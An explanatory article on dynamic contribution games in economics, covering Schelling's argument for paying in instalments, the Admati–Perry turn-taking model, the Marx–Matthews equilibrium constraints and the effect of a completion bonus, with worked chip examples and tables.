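# Dynamic contribution games and stepwise commitment to joint projects

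## Joint projects, free riding and the one-shot pledge

Dynamic contribution games are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In these models, several people, firms or states contribute over several rounds to a project that will benefit all of them. Everyone sees the running total before the next round begins, and no contract obliges anyone to continue. Charity appeals are the usual example. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, mention the "thermometers" that United Way, an American charity, uses to show donors how far a campaign has come. Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, add programmers who write open-source software together. Battaglini and Palfrey, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, give larger examples,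 such as street protests that start small and international agreements that take years to collect enough ratifications.

A finished joint project benefits those who paid nothing as well as those who paid, so each player would like the others to pay. Economists call this free riding. They use the models to study whether people who would refuse to commit the whole sum at once might still pay it in small steps, each watching what the others do.

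### Schelling's divided promise

The best-known argument that contributing in small steps might help is a single paragraph in Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*. Schelling imagined two parties who would each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other did the same. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep his million, and because both can foresee this, they may never reach an agreement. Schelling's remedy was to divide the gift into small consecutive payments. The same paragraph appears in Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the essay as a chapter.

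He gave three reasons why this helps. First, each party can test the other's good faith with a small sum. Second, neither ever has more than one instalment at risk, because each can stop as soon as the other does. If the million is split into a thousand payments, a cheat can cost his partner at most $1,000. Third, the change takes most of the risk out of the first payment, and both sides can plainly see what the trust between them is worth.

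The idea grew out of Schelling's account of threats. A government that receives foreign aid may not believe a donor who threatens to end all aid if funds are misused, since ending it would hurt them both. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse is easier to believe, and a few early cuts may be persuasive. Promises work similarly. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because each side expects further dealings and would lose them by cheating. If the parties expect no further dealings, they can create some by dividing the deal into parts. He also discussed "preparatory" bargains, minor deals that two wary parties make for practice before they take up a large issue. The Red Cross case needs no practice deals, because the instalments are themselves the gift.

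The argument applies only when a promise can be divided into steps, and Schelling warned that a party making a threat may be unable to divide the threatened act this way. Each side's contributions must also be visible to the other. If a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", no one can check whether it has kept its promise, so the parties may have to bargain over something observable instead, even if that is not quite what they care about.

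Schelling offered no model in this passage, and he did not explain why a party would pay the last instalment. A party that withholds it loses nothing, because no payments follow. If both parties expect cheating on the last payment, neither has a reason to make the one before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. The final payment therefore has to be worth making for its own sake. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews (2000) add an extra benefit that arrives all at once when the project is completed, and much of the theory depends on the size of that benefit.

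### The project in numbers

A threshold good is a shared good that yields all or a large part of its benefit only once total contributions reach a set level. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) uses Hardin's older term, "step good", for the extreme case, in which the good is worth nothing below the threshold and gains no value from contributions above it. Many real projects are less extreme. In an example from Duffy and colleagues, gifts for homeless people do some good from the first dollar and much more once there is enough money to build a shelter.

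Four quantities describe such a project. The completion point, X*, is the total contribution at which it is finished. The marginal benefit, λ (lambda), is what each player gains from one more unit contributed by anyone before completion. It is below 1, the unit's cost to the giver, so a player who gives a dollar gets back less than a dollar. The benefit jump, b, is the extra lump that each player receives at the moment of completion. Together these fix the fourth quantity, V, each player's whole benefit from the finished project:

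V = λX* + b

Contributions beyond X* add nothing.

In most of this literature, payments are also sunk, so the payer never gets the money back, whether or not the project is completed. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) compared sunk payments with a "subscription game", in which players pay only if their pledges together cover the cost, and found very different outcomes.

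With n players, the dilemma fits on one line:

V < X* < nV

The left half means that the project costs more than it is worth to any one player, so no player would pay for it alone. The right half means that the project is worth its cost to the group.

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund built a small laboratory version, which will serve as a running example. Three players have 6 chips each. A player earns 10 cents for each chip he keeps, while each chip he puts into the common account pays 5 cents to every player, including him, so λ = 0.5. At 12 chips the project is complete and each player receives a fixed 70 cents from the account. At 5 cents per chip, 12 chips would have paid each player only 60 cents, so the jump at completion is 10 cents, the value of one kept chip (b = 1). Counted in chips, V is 7, X* is 12 and nV is 21. Each player ends with 90 cents if everyone contributes 4 chips (70 from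 the account and 20 from the two chips he kept), and with 60 cents if nobody contributes.

### What counts as an equilibrium

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium. The basic kind is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy "maximizes his payoff if the strategies of the others are held fixed" (John Nash, quoted in *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game*, 2018). An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and a game can have many equilibria.

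In a game with several rounds, a strategy specifies what a player will do now and what he will do later after anything that might happen. It can include empty threats. Suppose a player threatens never to contribute again if anyone falls behind. If someone does, and one more chip from the player would finish the project and earn him more than a chip, he would rather contribute than carry out the threat. A Nash equilibrium can depend on such a threat as long as the players never reach a point where he would have to carry it out. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out these threats by requiring that no player can gain by departing from his strategy at any point in the game, including points the players never reach.

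A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on facts that affect future payoffs, such as the total so far, or the time left if there is a deadline. If the account holds 6 chips, and nobody is short of money, players behave in the same way whether two of them gave 3 each or one gave all 6. Georgiadis and Powell point out in their notes that players who behave like this cannot punish each other. Schelling relied on such punishment, so it makes a large difference which of the two definitions a paper adopts.

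In a game with several rounds, the discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one round later. With δ = 0.9, ten dollars in the next round are worth nine dollars now, and ten dollars two rounds from now are worth $8.10. A player with a low δ is impatient and so has less to fear from losing the others' future cooperation.

### Solving the one-shot game

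The benchmark is the one-shot game, in which all players contribute once, at the same time. With no later rounds, players have no future payoffs to discount and no chance to punish a broken promise, so Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept needed.

Suppose the other players' gifts leave the project short by g. If the remaining player gives less than g, the project stays unfinished and he gets back only λ on each unit, so he would do better to give nothing. If he gives more than g, the excess is wasted. He therefore gives either nothing or exactly g.

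If he gives nothing, he enjoys the benefit of the unfinished project, λ(X* − g). If he fills the gap, he pays g and enjoys λX* + b. Filling it thus brings him λg + b more in benefit, at a cost of g, and he is willing to do it when

λg + b ≥ g, or in other words when g ≤ b/(1−λ)

The critical contribution, b/(1−λ), is the most a player would give to complete the project at once rather than leave it unfinished. Each unit he gives returns λ to him, so he loses only 1−λ per unit, and the jump b covers that loss for up to b/(1−λ) units.

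It follows that the one-shot game has an equilibrium in which the players finish the project only if they can divide X* among themselves without asking anyone for more than his critical contribution. So the critical contributions have to add up to at least X*. For n identical players, the condition is

n × b/(1−λ) ≥ X*

Duffy and colleagues put it the other way about: when X* is larger than n × b/(1−λ), giving nothing is the only equilibrium.

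Giving nothing remains an equilibrium even when the condition holds. The assumption V < X* is equivalent to b/(1−λ) < X*, so the whole cost exceeds a player's critical contribution. If he expects nothing from the others, his gap is the whole cost, and he gives nothing. Tajika (2019), in *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game*, explains this with two donors. If one gives nothing, completing the project alone would cost the other more than it is worth to him, so he gives nothing either.

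The completion condition is stricter than the requirement that the project be worth its cost, because a free rider who leaves the project unfinished still receives the benefit that arrives before completion. If λ is zero, the project yields nothing until it is complete. V and the critical contribution then both equal b, and the condition becomes nV ≥ X*, which the dilemma already guarantees. Any worthwhile project of this kind therefore has a one-shot equilibrium in which the players complete it. Tajika treats this result as well known, and credits Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) for the case where each player gives either a fixed amount or nothing, and Nitzan and Romano (1990) and Andreoni (1998) for gifts of any size.

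In the running example the damage is severe. The finished project is worth 7 chips to each player, yet the critical contribution is 1/(1−0.5), or 2 chips. Once the others have put in 10 chips, a player already draws the value of 5 from the account without lifting a finger, and completion would bring him only 2 more. Here are his earnings, in cents, for different amounts given by the other two together:

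| Others' total (chips) | Gap to 12 | He gives nothing | He fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 90 | 70 |
| 8 | 4 | 100 | 90 |
| 9 | 3 | 105 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 11 | 1 | 115 | 120 |

The second row is the fair plan, in which everyone gives 4. A player who backs out earns 100 cents instead of 90, while the two who contributed earn 60 each, the same as if nobody had given anything. An unequal split does not help, because at least one of the three players would still have to give 4 or more of the 12 chips, and none is willing to give more than 2. The three critical contributions add up to 6, half of what the project needs. The only equilibrium of the one-shot game is therefore to give nothing, which leaves each player with 60 cents instead of the 90 they would earn under the fair plan.

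### Coordination game or prisoners' dilemma

The size of the jump determines what kind of problem the players face. If b in the example rises from 1 chip to 3, the critical contribution rises to 6, and the finished project pays each player 90 cents. If all three players give 4 chips, each earns 110 cents, while a player who backs out earns 100. No player gains by backing out, so the plan is an equilibrium.

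But giving nothing is still an equilibrium, and so are many unequal plans. Two players might give 5 chips each and the third 2, which would leave them with 100, 100 and 130 cents, and again none of them would gain by changing his gift alone. This is a coordination game. The players would all like to finish, and each will do his part if he expects the others to do theirs, but they have to settle on one of many plans without knowing which one the others have in mind. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), a laboratory study in which two people had to recycle 84 items between them, describes the same pattern. In equilibrium, either both do nothing or their efforts add up to exactly 84, however they divide the work.

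Without the jump (b = 0), the critical contribution is zero. A chip in the account returns 5 cents to the player who gave up 10 cents for it, whatever the others do and however close the project is to completion. Yet if each of the three players gave 4 chips, they would each have 80 cents instead of 60. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which every player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever he expects of the others, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Reassurance doesn't help, because a player who was certain that the others would contribute would still keep his chips.

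The running example lies between the two. As in a prisoners' dilemma, the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is for everyone to give nothing. But unlike in a prisoners' dilemma, a player's refusal depends on how much is left to pay. The bottom row of the table shows that he would put in the last chip if the others had brought the total to 11. He refuses in the one-shot game because the single payment it requires is too large. Duffy and colleagues chose their numbers with this in mind. They calculate that with any jump between half a chip and two chips, the project cannot be completed in equilibrium in one round but can be over four, for example if each player gives one chip per round. With a jump above two chips, the critical contribution exceeds 4, a third of the cost, and one round is enough.

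## Taking turns: why the Admati–Perry project often fails

In Duffy and colleagues' example, players need several rounds to finish a project that they would never finish in one. The opposite is true of some projects in Admati and Perry's model, one of the earliest in this field. Two players could finish these projects by each paying once, at the same time, but they never start if they have to take turns.

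Two players take turns contributing to a project, one per round. The player whose turn it is can contribute any amount, including nothing. Contributions are sunk, and there is no last round, so the game continues until the project is complete. The project yields nothing before completion (λ = 0), when each player receives the same benefit, V.

Admati and Perry also assumed that each further unit a player contributes in the same round costs him more than the one before, just as a volunteer's tenth hour of work in a day is harder on him than his first. Formally, contributing z units in one round costs the player w(z), where w is strictly convex. In Duffy and colleagues' example, by contrast, a chip costs its giver the same however many he gives.

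Suppose V is 10, δ is 0.9, and w is almost linear, so that z units cost only slightly more than z. A project of 12 units then costs about 12 and is worth 20 to the pair. In the one-shot game, each player's critical contribution is about 10, so there is an equilibrium in which each contributes 6 and gains about 4, but when the same two players take turns, neither ever contributes anything.

### Working back from completion

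A game without a last round has no final move to reason back from, but a project that gets finished does have a final payment. Suppose x units are missing. If the player whose turn it is pays for them, he gets V now. The best he can hope for by waiting is that the other player finishes in the next round, which is worth δV to him today. Waiting saves him w(x) and costs him at least (1−δ)V. The largest final payment he is sure to make, R1, leaves him indifferent between the two:

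w(R1) = (1−δ)V

In the example this comes to 1, the price of one round's delay.

Now suppose that somewhat more than R1 is missing. The player can reduce the gap to R1 and leave the other to finish, which brings him δV, or 9, less whatever he pays. If he pays nothing, the other player reduces the gap to R1 instead. The project then finishes a round later, and the final bill comes to him. A player who makes the final payment is left with 10 − 1 = 9, and 9 in two rounds' time is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 now. He will therefore pay up to 9 − 7.29 = 1.71 to avoid that position. In symbols:

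δV − w(R2) = δ³V, so w(R2) = δ(1−δ²)V

One step further back, a player who pays R3 can expect the other to pay R2, after which he makes the final payment himself. That prospect is worth 7.29 to him now, before he subtracts R3. If he passes, the other player pays R3, and two rounds from now he has to pay R2, in a position worth 7.29 at that time and 5.90 today. He will pay up to the difference, about 1.39. The same comparison holds at every earlier step. A player who passes will find himself, two rounds later, one payment further from completion than if he had paid. For k of 2 or more, then:

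w(Rk) = δ^(2k−3) × (1−δ²)V

Each step back from R2 multiplies the cost a player will bear by δ², which is 0.81 in the example. When the gap lies between two of these marks, the player contributes just enough to reduce it to the next mark, so the first contribution to a project usually covers only part of a step.

A player could also try to save time by making two payments at once. With 2.71 units missing, he could pay all 2.71 and collect 10 immediately, instead of paying 1.71 and waiting a round. Finishing a round earlier is worth 1 to him. The last unit would cost exactly 1 by itself, but because costs are convex, it costs slightly more when added to the other 1.71, so he leaves it for his partner. The difference is tiny when costs are nearly linear, but it is enough to rule out every other way of playing, so the equilibrium path is unique, as Admati and Perry found.

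The table shows results for V = 10 and δ = 0.9, first for nearly linear costs and then for steeply rising costs, w(z) = z².

| Payment, counted from the end | Most the payer will bear | Largest project so far, nearly linear costs | Size of payment, w(z) = z² | Largest project so far, w(z) = z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd from last | 1.71 | 2.71 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
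| 3rd from last | 1.39 | 4.10 | 1.18 | 3.48 |
| 4th from last | 1.12 | 5.22 | 1.06 | 4.54 |
| 5th from last | 0.91 | 6.13 | 0.95 | 5.50 |
| Limit, with endless payments | | 10.00 | | 14.08 |

### A project worth 20 that nobody starts

With nearly linear costs, the size of a payment almost equals its cost, so the payments are easy to add up. The last one is (1−δ)V, and the earlier ones sum to δ(1−δ²)V × (1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = δV, so the total is exactly V.

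The players' payments can therefore never add up to more than 10, however many rounds they have. They cannot complete the 12-unit project, and because both can work this out in advance, neither makes even a small first payment. The same is true of any project that costs more than V, including one that costs 10.50 and is worth 20. The pair can complete only projects that either player would have been willing to pay for alone.

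Taking turns even spoils some projects that a single player would have built. If a project costs 9 units, a player who paid for it all at once would gain 1, and his partner would gain 10 without paying. In the turn-taking equilibrium, each player tries to leave as much as possible to the other, and they need twelve payments, the first of them less than a tenth of a unit. The delay removes most of the project's value. Discounted to the first round, the first mover's gain is still about 1, but his partner's falls from 10 to 0.98.

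Small steps do not help here because a player's willingness to pay depends on how much he would lose by passing. Near the end he would lose a lot. Far from the end, he has longer to wait for completion and still has several instalments of his own to pay, so his stake in the project is small, and he would lose only 19 per cent of it by passing. Schelling's donors were supposed to keep paying because each feared that the other would stop. In this game nobody stops in response to a missed turn, and the partner pays the same instalment a round later.

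### When costs rise steeply

The result is better with the second cost function, w(z) = z². If the project needs 5 units, the players complete it in five contributions of about 0.46, 1.06, 1.18, 1.31 and 1.00. The player who moves first makes three of these and his partner makes two. Valued at the first round, their gains are about 4.6 and 4.3, respectively.

Stepwise commitment helps here mainly because splitting the work into steps makes it cheaper. One person who supplied all 5 units in a single round would bear a cost of 25, more than the project is worth to both players together, whereas the five equilibrium payments cost about 5.4 in all. A lone builder, who has no partner to trust, could save in the same way. If he supplied one unit a round for five rounds, he would come out about 2.5 ahead. The two players could also cooperate in a single round. If each supplied 2.5 units at once,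 each would bear a cost of 6.25 for a benefit of 10, and neither would gain by backing out. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2023), in *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, assume linear costs because, with convex costs, gradual payment may be the best plan on technical grounds alone.

Free riding also does little damage when costs are this steep. Two players who could sign a binding contract, but still had to pay in turns, would finish the 5-unit project in four payments and gain about 9.3 between them, against about 8.9 without the contract. They would find it worthwhile to build anything up to about 14.1 units, and the table shows that players without a contract can complete projects of almost exactly that size. Admati and Perry proved that players may fail to complete a worthwhile project, but how often that happens depends heavily on the shape of the costs, and the worst cases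 occur when costs are close to linear.

### Which rule does the damage

Admati and Perry found that the outcome is efficient in the subscription game, where payments are not sunk. Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, reports that Admati and Perry saw the sunk payments as a source of the small steps. Marx and Matthews, in an appendix to their 2000 paper, kept the payments sunk and found three other rule changes, each of which can restore completion.

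If costs are exactly linear, the project of 12 units has an equilibrium in which player 1 pays X* − V, or 2, and player 2 pays V, or 10, in the next round. Player 2 pays exactly what the project is worth to him, so he gains nothing and player 1 gets the whole surplus, 9 − 2 = 7.

Player 2 is indifferent between finishing the job and paying 9, which would leave the last unit for player 1 to supply a round later. Paying 9 would save him 1, but he would lose 1 from the delay. The equilibrium therefore relies on his choosing to finish. If each extra unit costs even slightly more than the one before, the last unit costs him more than he would lose from the delay, so he leaves it to player 1, and the chain of ever smaller payments starts again.

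Even with exactly linear costs, completion is only one possibility. Iaryczower and colleagues note that the gradual equilibrium still exists alongside the quick one. Samejima, who sets out the strategies in full, shows that the players' roles can also be reversed, so that player 1 passes in the first round, player 2 pays 2, and player 1 then pays 10. Either player can end up with the surplus, depending on which player they both expect to pay the larger amount. The players complete the project only if it costs no more than V + δV, which is 19 here, because player 1 will not pay more than 9 for a benefit that arrives a round later. They therefore abandon a project that costs 19.50 even though it is worth 20.

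Another change is to give the game a last round known to both players. Suppose there are only two rounds and costs are nearly linear. The second mover cannot leave the last unit to anyone else, so he will contribute up to about 10 to complete the project. The first mover therefore contributes 2 and leaves him the other 10. The payoffs are about 7 and 0 again, but they no longer depend on how an indifferent player chooses. In a longer game with a fixed end, the last two movers will still finish any project with no more than about 19 units missing, whatever the players have done before, though the players may waste a good deal of time first. The surplus goes to the player who does not have the last move.

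The remaining change is to let both players contribute in any round. With nearly linear costs, they can then complete the 12-unit project in the first round by paying 6 each. If either player pays less than his share, he has to make up the rest alone in the next round, and the other pays nothing more. A player who held back his 6 would therefore have to pay it a round later, and would gain 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 instead of 4. The players can divide the surplus of 8 equally, or in any other way that requires neither to pay more than 10. Two players can complete a project of almost 20 units this way, without delay. As in the one-shot game, though, paying nothing is also an equilibrium.

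Marx and Matthews attribute the failure mostly to the forced alternation, and the rule for shortfalls helps explain why. Suppose player 1 has left a single unit, or slightly less, for player 2 to supply. If both can contribute in every round, player 2 can refuse because he expects player 1 to supply it in that same round. He loses nothing by refusing, so his refusal is believable, and player 1 gains nothing by leaving the unit. When the players have to alternate, player 1 cannot contribute in the next round. Player 2 can then refuse only by delaying the project, which would lose him at least 1, so he supplies the shortfall. Each player can therefore always make the other supply a small amount by ending his turn, and this produces the whole sequence of shrinking contributions.

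The other two remedies are also harder to rely on, because costs are seldom exactly linear and a deadline works only if the players cannot extend it. But few real donors or states have to wait for a partner's move before they can contribute, so forced turns are both the most damaging and the least realistic of Admati and Perry's assumptions.

### Unequal partners and larger teams

Samejima and Iaryczower and colleagues both trace a complication to a 2003 paper by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel. Compte and Jehiel kept the forced turns and the endless game, but made costs linear and let one player value the project more than the other. The small steps disappeared, leaving at most two large payments.

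Suppose that the project is worth 9 to one player and 11 to the other, with δ still 0.9. The keener player can leave at most 0.9 for his partner to finish, because a round's delay costs the partner only 0.1 × 9. The same delay costs the keener player 1.1, which is more than he could save by waiting, so he finishes the project himself whenever the missing amount is below 11. If the project needs 12 units, the partner, knowing this, pays 1 and the keener player pays the other 11.

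In the 2022 version of their paper, Iaryczower and colleagues attribute this to the inability of the player who values the project most to commit to leaving it unfinished. So the partner ends up with 8.1 − 1 = 7.1, and the keener player with nothing. Moving first would not help the keener player, because he would pass and the same two payments would follow a round later.

With identical players and linear costs, the quick equilibrium relied on an indifferent player's choice. Here the keener player strictly prefers to finish, by a margin of 0.2, so a very slight curve in the costs would not stop him from completing the last piece. Forced turns do not make a project fail by themselves, but they do when the two players value it almost equally and costs curve upwards at least a little. Among unequal players, the remaining failures come from impatience. Under Samejima's condition for completion,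 the cost must be below the keener player's valuation plus δ times the other's. In this example that sum is 19.1, against a joint value of 20, and the gap closes as δ approaches 1.

Both results concern two people. Iaryczower and colleagues study teams of two groups, such as junior and senior researchers in a laboratory, with members of the same group being alike. In each round, a random draw picks one person, who may then contribute. Costs are linear. If each group has a single member, two large contributions finish the project, as in Compte and Jehiel's model. Larger groups contribute in small steps again, because a member who holds back can count on a colleague of the same type to do the work if that colleague is drawn next.

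The effect already appears in the final payment. A person who waits risks being drawn again next time and having to pay then, and this risk shrinks as the team grows. By their formula, if V is 10, δ is 0.9 and everyone is equally likely to be drawn, a member of a team of four would pay up to 1.29 to finish the project if all the others would do the same. In a team of twenty, he would pay at most 1.05.

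In large projects, the two groups take turns of their own accord. One group works for a stretch while the other does nothing, and then they swap. The expected delay grows faster than the size of the project, and beyond a certain size the team does not complete it, even if it is well worth the cost. Some worthwhile projects fail even as δ approaches 1, whereas in the two-person games with linear costs, enough patience would have prevented this.

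A team of two equally large groups that value the result differently can still complete larger projects than a team of identical people, even if the difference is slight. This advantage fades as the groups grow. Throughout the model, only one person can contribute in any round, as in Admati and Perry's game.

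## Contributing in rounds: how small steps hold off free riding

Three players with 6 chips each cannot complete the 12-chip project in a single round, because nobody will give more than 2 chips at once and an equal share is 4. They can complete it in two rounds if each puts in 2 chips, sees the total, and then puts in 2 more. Marx and Matthews explained why this works, and how large the steps can be, in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*. Unlike Admati and Perry's players, theirs never have to wait for a turn and get some use out of a half-built project.

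### The rules of the game

In each round, each of n players can contribute any amount, and all choose at the same time. Contributions cannot be recovered, and each unit costs its giver the same no matter how much he gives. After each round, the players learn the new total but not who gave what. The game may have a known last round or go on indefinitely.

The project pays out as it grows. Each unit contributed brings every player a small benefit in that round and every later one, and λ is the value of the whole stream at the time of the payment. With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a chip in the account yields each player 0.05 chips per round, and 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5. If z_i(t) is what player i pays in round t, and X(t) is the total after that round, his payoff is the sum over all rounds of

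δ^t × [(1−δ) × f(X(t)) − z_i(t)]

where f(X) is λX before completion and V afterwards.

Matthews (2011) interprets the same formula differently in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, a more general study of such games. The players may be perfectly patient, but the campaign ends with probability 1−δ after each round, and they receive their payoffs only when it ends. A low δ then means a high risk that the campaign will end after any given round.

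In the laboratory version, the players receive everything after the last round, a few minutes later, so there is no discounting (δ = 1).

### Skipping one payment out of four

Suppose the three players plan to give one chip each per round for four rounds. Each follows what economists call a "grim" strategy, contributing as agreed until the total differs from the plan and then never contributing again. A player who keeps to the plan ends up with 9 chips' worth, 7 from the finished project and 2 that he never spent.

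Splitting the payment into rounds lowers what a player saves by skipping his turn. Each chip he withholds saves him only half a chip, because he also loses the half chip of benefit it would have brought him. Withholding all 4 chips in the one-shot game therefore saves him 2, while skipping one round of the four-round plan saves him half a chip. Splitting also lets the other two players stop paying if he skips. In the one-shot game, they have already put in 8 chips by the time they learn that he gave nothing. In the first round of the four-round plan, they have put in only 2, and they will put in the other 6 only if he pays.

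Here is what happens, in chips, to a player who stops for good in a given round:

| Round in which he stops | Net saving on his own payments | Lost benefit from the others' later payments | Lost jump | What he ends up with (9 if he keeps paying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.5 |

If he stopped in round 1, he would save 2 chips, as in the one-shot game, but lose 4. In round 4 the others have nothing left to withhold, so only the jump gives him a reason to contribute. The jump is worth one chip to him, which is more than the half chip he loses on balance by making the last contribution. Schelling's argument did not include this final step.

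The plan is weakest at the end. At the laboratory's rate of 10 cents a chip, a player who stops in round 1 gives up 20 cents, while one who stops in round 4 gives up 5 cents.

### When a plan holds together

Marx and Matthews turned this comparison into a general test. Let T be the round in which the plan completes the project, and let Z_−i(t) be what everyone except player i is due to pay in round t. Player i has no reason to stop in round t if

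(1−λ) × [z_i(t) + δz_i(t+1) + … + δ^(T−t) z_i(T)] ≤ λ × [δZ_−i(t+1) + … + δ^(T−t) Z_−i(T)] + δ^(T−t) b

This is the under-contributing constraint. The left side is the net cost of all his remaining payments, including the present one. The right side is the benefit he will get from the others' later payments, plus the jump, all discounted to the present. The others' payments in round t are on neither side because he benefits from them whether he pays or not. For round 1 of the four-chip plan, the left side is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4.

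A player can also depart from a plan by contributing too much. If only a little is missing, an impatient player might cover it all himself to receive the jump a round earlier. The over-contributing constraint requires that he gain nothing by this. It usually matters only for plans that leave a tiny amount to the end. In the running example with δ = 0.9, the players cannot plan to leave less than about 0.15 chips in total for the last round, because one of them would rather cover it immediately. Without discounting, the constraint never binds, since a player gains nothing by finishing early and has to cover the others' shares.

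Marx and Matthews show in Theorem 1 that the players can follow a plan in a Nash equilibrium exactly when it satisfies both constraints for every player in every round. Two constraints are enough, even though a player could depart from the plan in endless ways, because the others never pay again once he has departed. Any further unit he gives then costs him 1−λ on balance, unless he completes the project. If completion is worth its price to him, he does best to pay it immediately. He therefore needs to compare the plan only with paying nothing more and with finishing the project immediately.

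The theorem also rules out every plan that fails the test, whatever threats the players make. The worst the others can do to a player is to stop contributing, because they cannot take their contributions back and anything they add helps him. Matthews uses the same argument for a much wider class of games. Since stopping is the worst punishment and the total alone reveals a departure from the plan, the players would gain nothing by seeing each other's individual contributions. Stopping also hurts the players who kept to the plan, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't settle whether they would go through with it, which is the subject of the next section.

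Contributors do need to see the total clearly. In *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021), partners improve a shared technology, but each partner's effort is hidden, and improvements arrive at random times and in random sizes. A month without progress may mean that someone is shirking or that everyone was unlucky. In the only equilibrium in which the partners always behave alike, no punishment is possible, and effort depends only on how good the technology already is. In the other equilibria, no one works beyond the point at which a lone innovator would stop. The problem hardly affects charity appeals, because donors can count the money. It is far more serious in joint research, where partners see results but have to guess at the effort behind them.

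### How large the steps can be

We can find the largest payments that identical players can make by starting with the last round. No round follows it, so a player will pay at most his critical contribution, b/(1−λ), as in the one-shot game.

In the round before, a player looks ahead to a last payment that leaves him exactly indifferent between paying and stopping. He can therefore value his future as if he were going to collect the benefit of the others' next payments and then quit. If each of the others is due to pay c in the next round, that benefit is worth δ × λ × (n−1) × c to him now. A payment of c′ today costs him (1−λ)c′ on balance. Setting the two equal gives

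c′ = δ × (n−1)λ/(1−λ) × c

and the same rule applies at every earlier round. The others' next payments just cover the net cost of the present one.

With three players and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2δ. Without discounting, each player can contribute 2 chips in the last round, 4 in the round before, 8 in the round before that, and so on. The table shows the largest project three players could complete if they had enough chips and the jump stayed at one chip.

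| Number of rounds | Largest first payment each, δ = 1 | Largest project, δ = 1 | Largest first payment each, δ = 0.9 | Largest project, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 3.6 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 6.5 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 90 | 11.7 | 71.2 |

The 12-chip project lies between 6 and 18, so two rounds are enough. Each player pays 2 chips and then 2 more, well within the limit of 4 for the first round. In the last round, a player is indifferent between paying and stopping, since he gets 9 chips' worth either way. Spreading the payments over more rounds gives him a definite reason to pay in each round, which is one argument for the slower plan of one chip at a time.

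The payments in these maximal plans start large and shrink. Schelling's remark about testing a partner's good faith with a small sum would suggest the opposite, but the players in this model have no doubts about each other's character. They know each other's payoffs and expect the plan to succeed. The early payments can therefore be large, because the rest of the plan depends on them.

Duffy and colleagues list other plans that work in their four-round game. In one, each player gives 2 chips, then 1, then 1, and nothing in the last round. In another, each gives 3 chips and then 1. Allowing for delays before the first contribution adds more plans to the list. Giving nothing also remains an equilibrium, as in the one-shot game.

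Some of the plans are very unfair. Suppose two players give 2, 2, 1 and 1 chips over the four rounds, while the third gives nothing. The project gets its 12 chips. The two contributors, having given everything they had, end up with 7 chips' worth each, and the free rider gets 13. Neither contributor can do better by stopping, because his partner would then stop too. A contributor who stopped in round 1, for instance, would keep his 6 chips and gain one more from his partner's first contribution, for the same total of 7. So two players who depend on each other can fund the whole project even though the third has no reason to contribute. This could not happen in a single round, because each contributor would have to give 6 chips at once.

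### What the jump does

The recursion starts from the jump, b. If b = 0 and there is a known last round, the largest contribution in that round is zero, and so is every contribution before it, no matter how many rounds there are. The last of Schelling's instalments has the same problem.

Even a very small jump changes this, such as a tenth of a chip, which is one cent in the laboratory. Without discounting, and if players can divide their chips, the most each player can pay in the last round is 0.2 chips. This limit doubles with each earlier round, to 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. The limits for the last four rounds add up to 3 chips, one less than each player's share, so the group needs five rounds. Each player can then pay 1, 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 chips. With a bonus of one cent per player at the end, the group can complete a project that raises each player's earnings from 60 cents to 81.

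This is correct as game theory, but each player has to trust that everyone will care about that one cent five rounds from now, and that everyone else trusts this too. Players must also be able to contribute very small amounts. If they can give only whole chips, the last contribution has a net cost of at least half a chip, which is why the range of workable jumps that Duffy and colleagues calculated starts there. A larger jump leaves room for a coarser unit and for a player who is slightly careless or spiteful.

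Duffy and colleagues point out that Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, reach a similar conclusion with different rules. In their game, one player at a time decides whether to add to the total or end the game. If completing the project brings a jump in payoffs, the total rises gradually, with a limit on each new contribution. Without that jump, nobody will make the last contribution, so nobody starts contributing.

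For extra rounds to help, the players need benefits along the way as well as the jump. If the project yields nothing until completion (λ = 0), the multiplier is zero. Extra rounds then do not let the players complete larger projects, because the others' next payments benefit a player only if he pays his own share of the rest. But extra rounds are unnecessary for such projects, since one round is enough to complete any that is worth its cost.

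Between these cases there is a neat formula. One round is enough for a project of up to n × b/(1−λ). Suppose that each unit costs more than it is worth to the whole group before completion, so that nλ is below 1. Then the multiplier is below 1 too, and the payments shrink as we count back from the end. With no discounting and an unlimited number of rounds, they add up to

n × b/(1−nλ)

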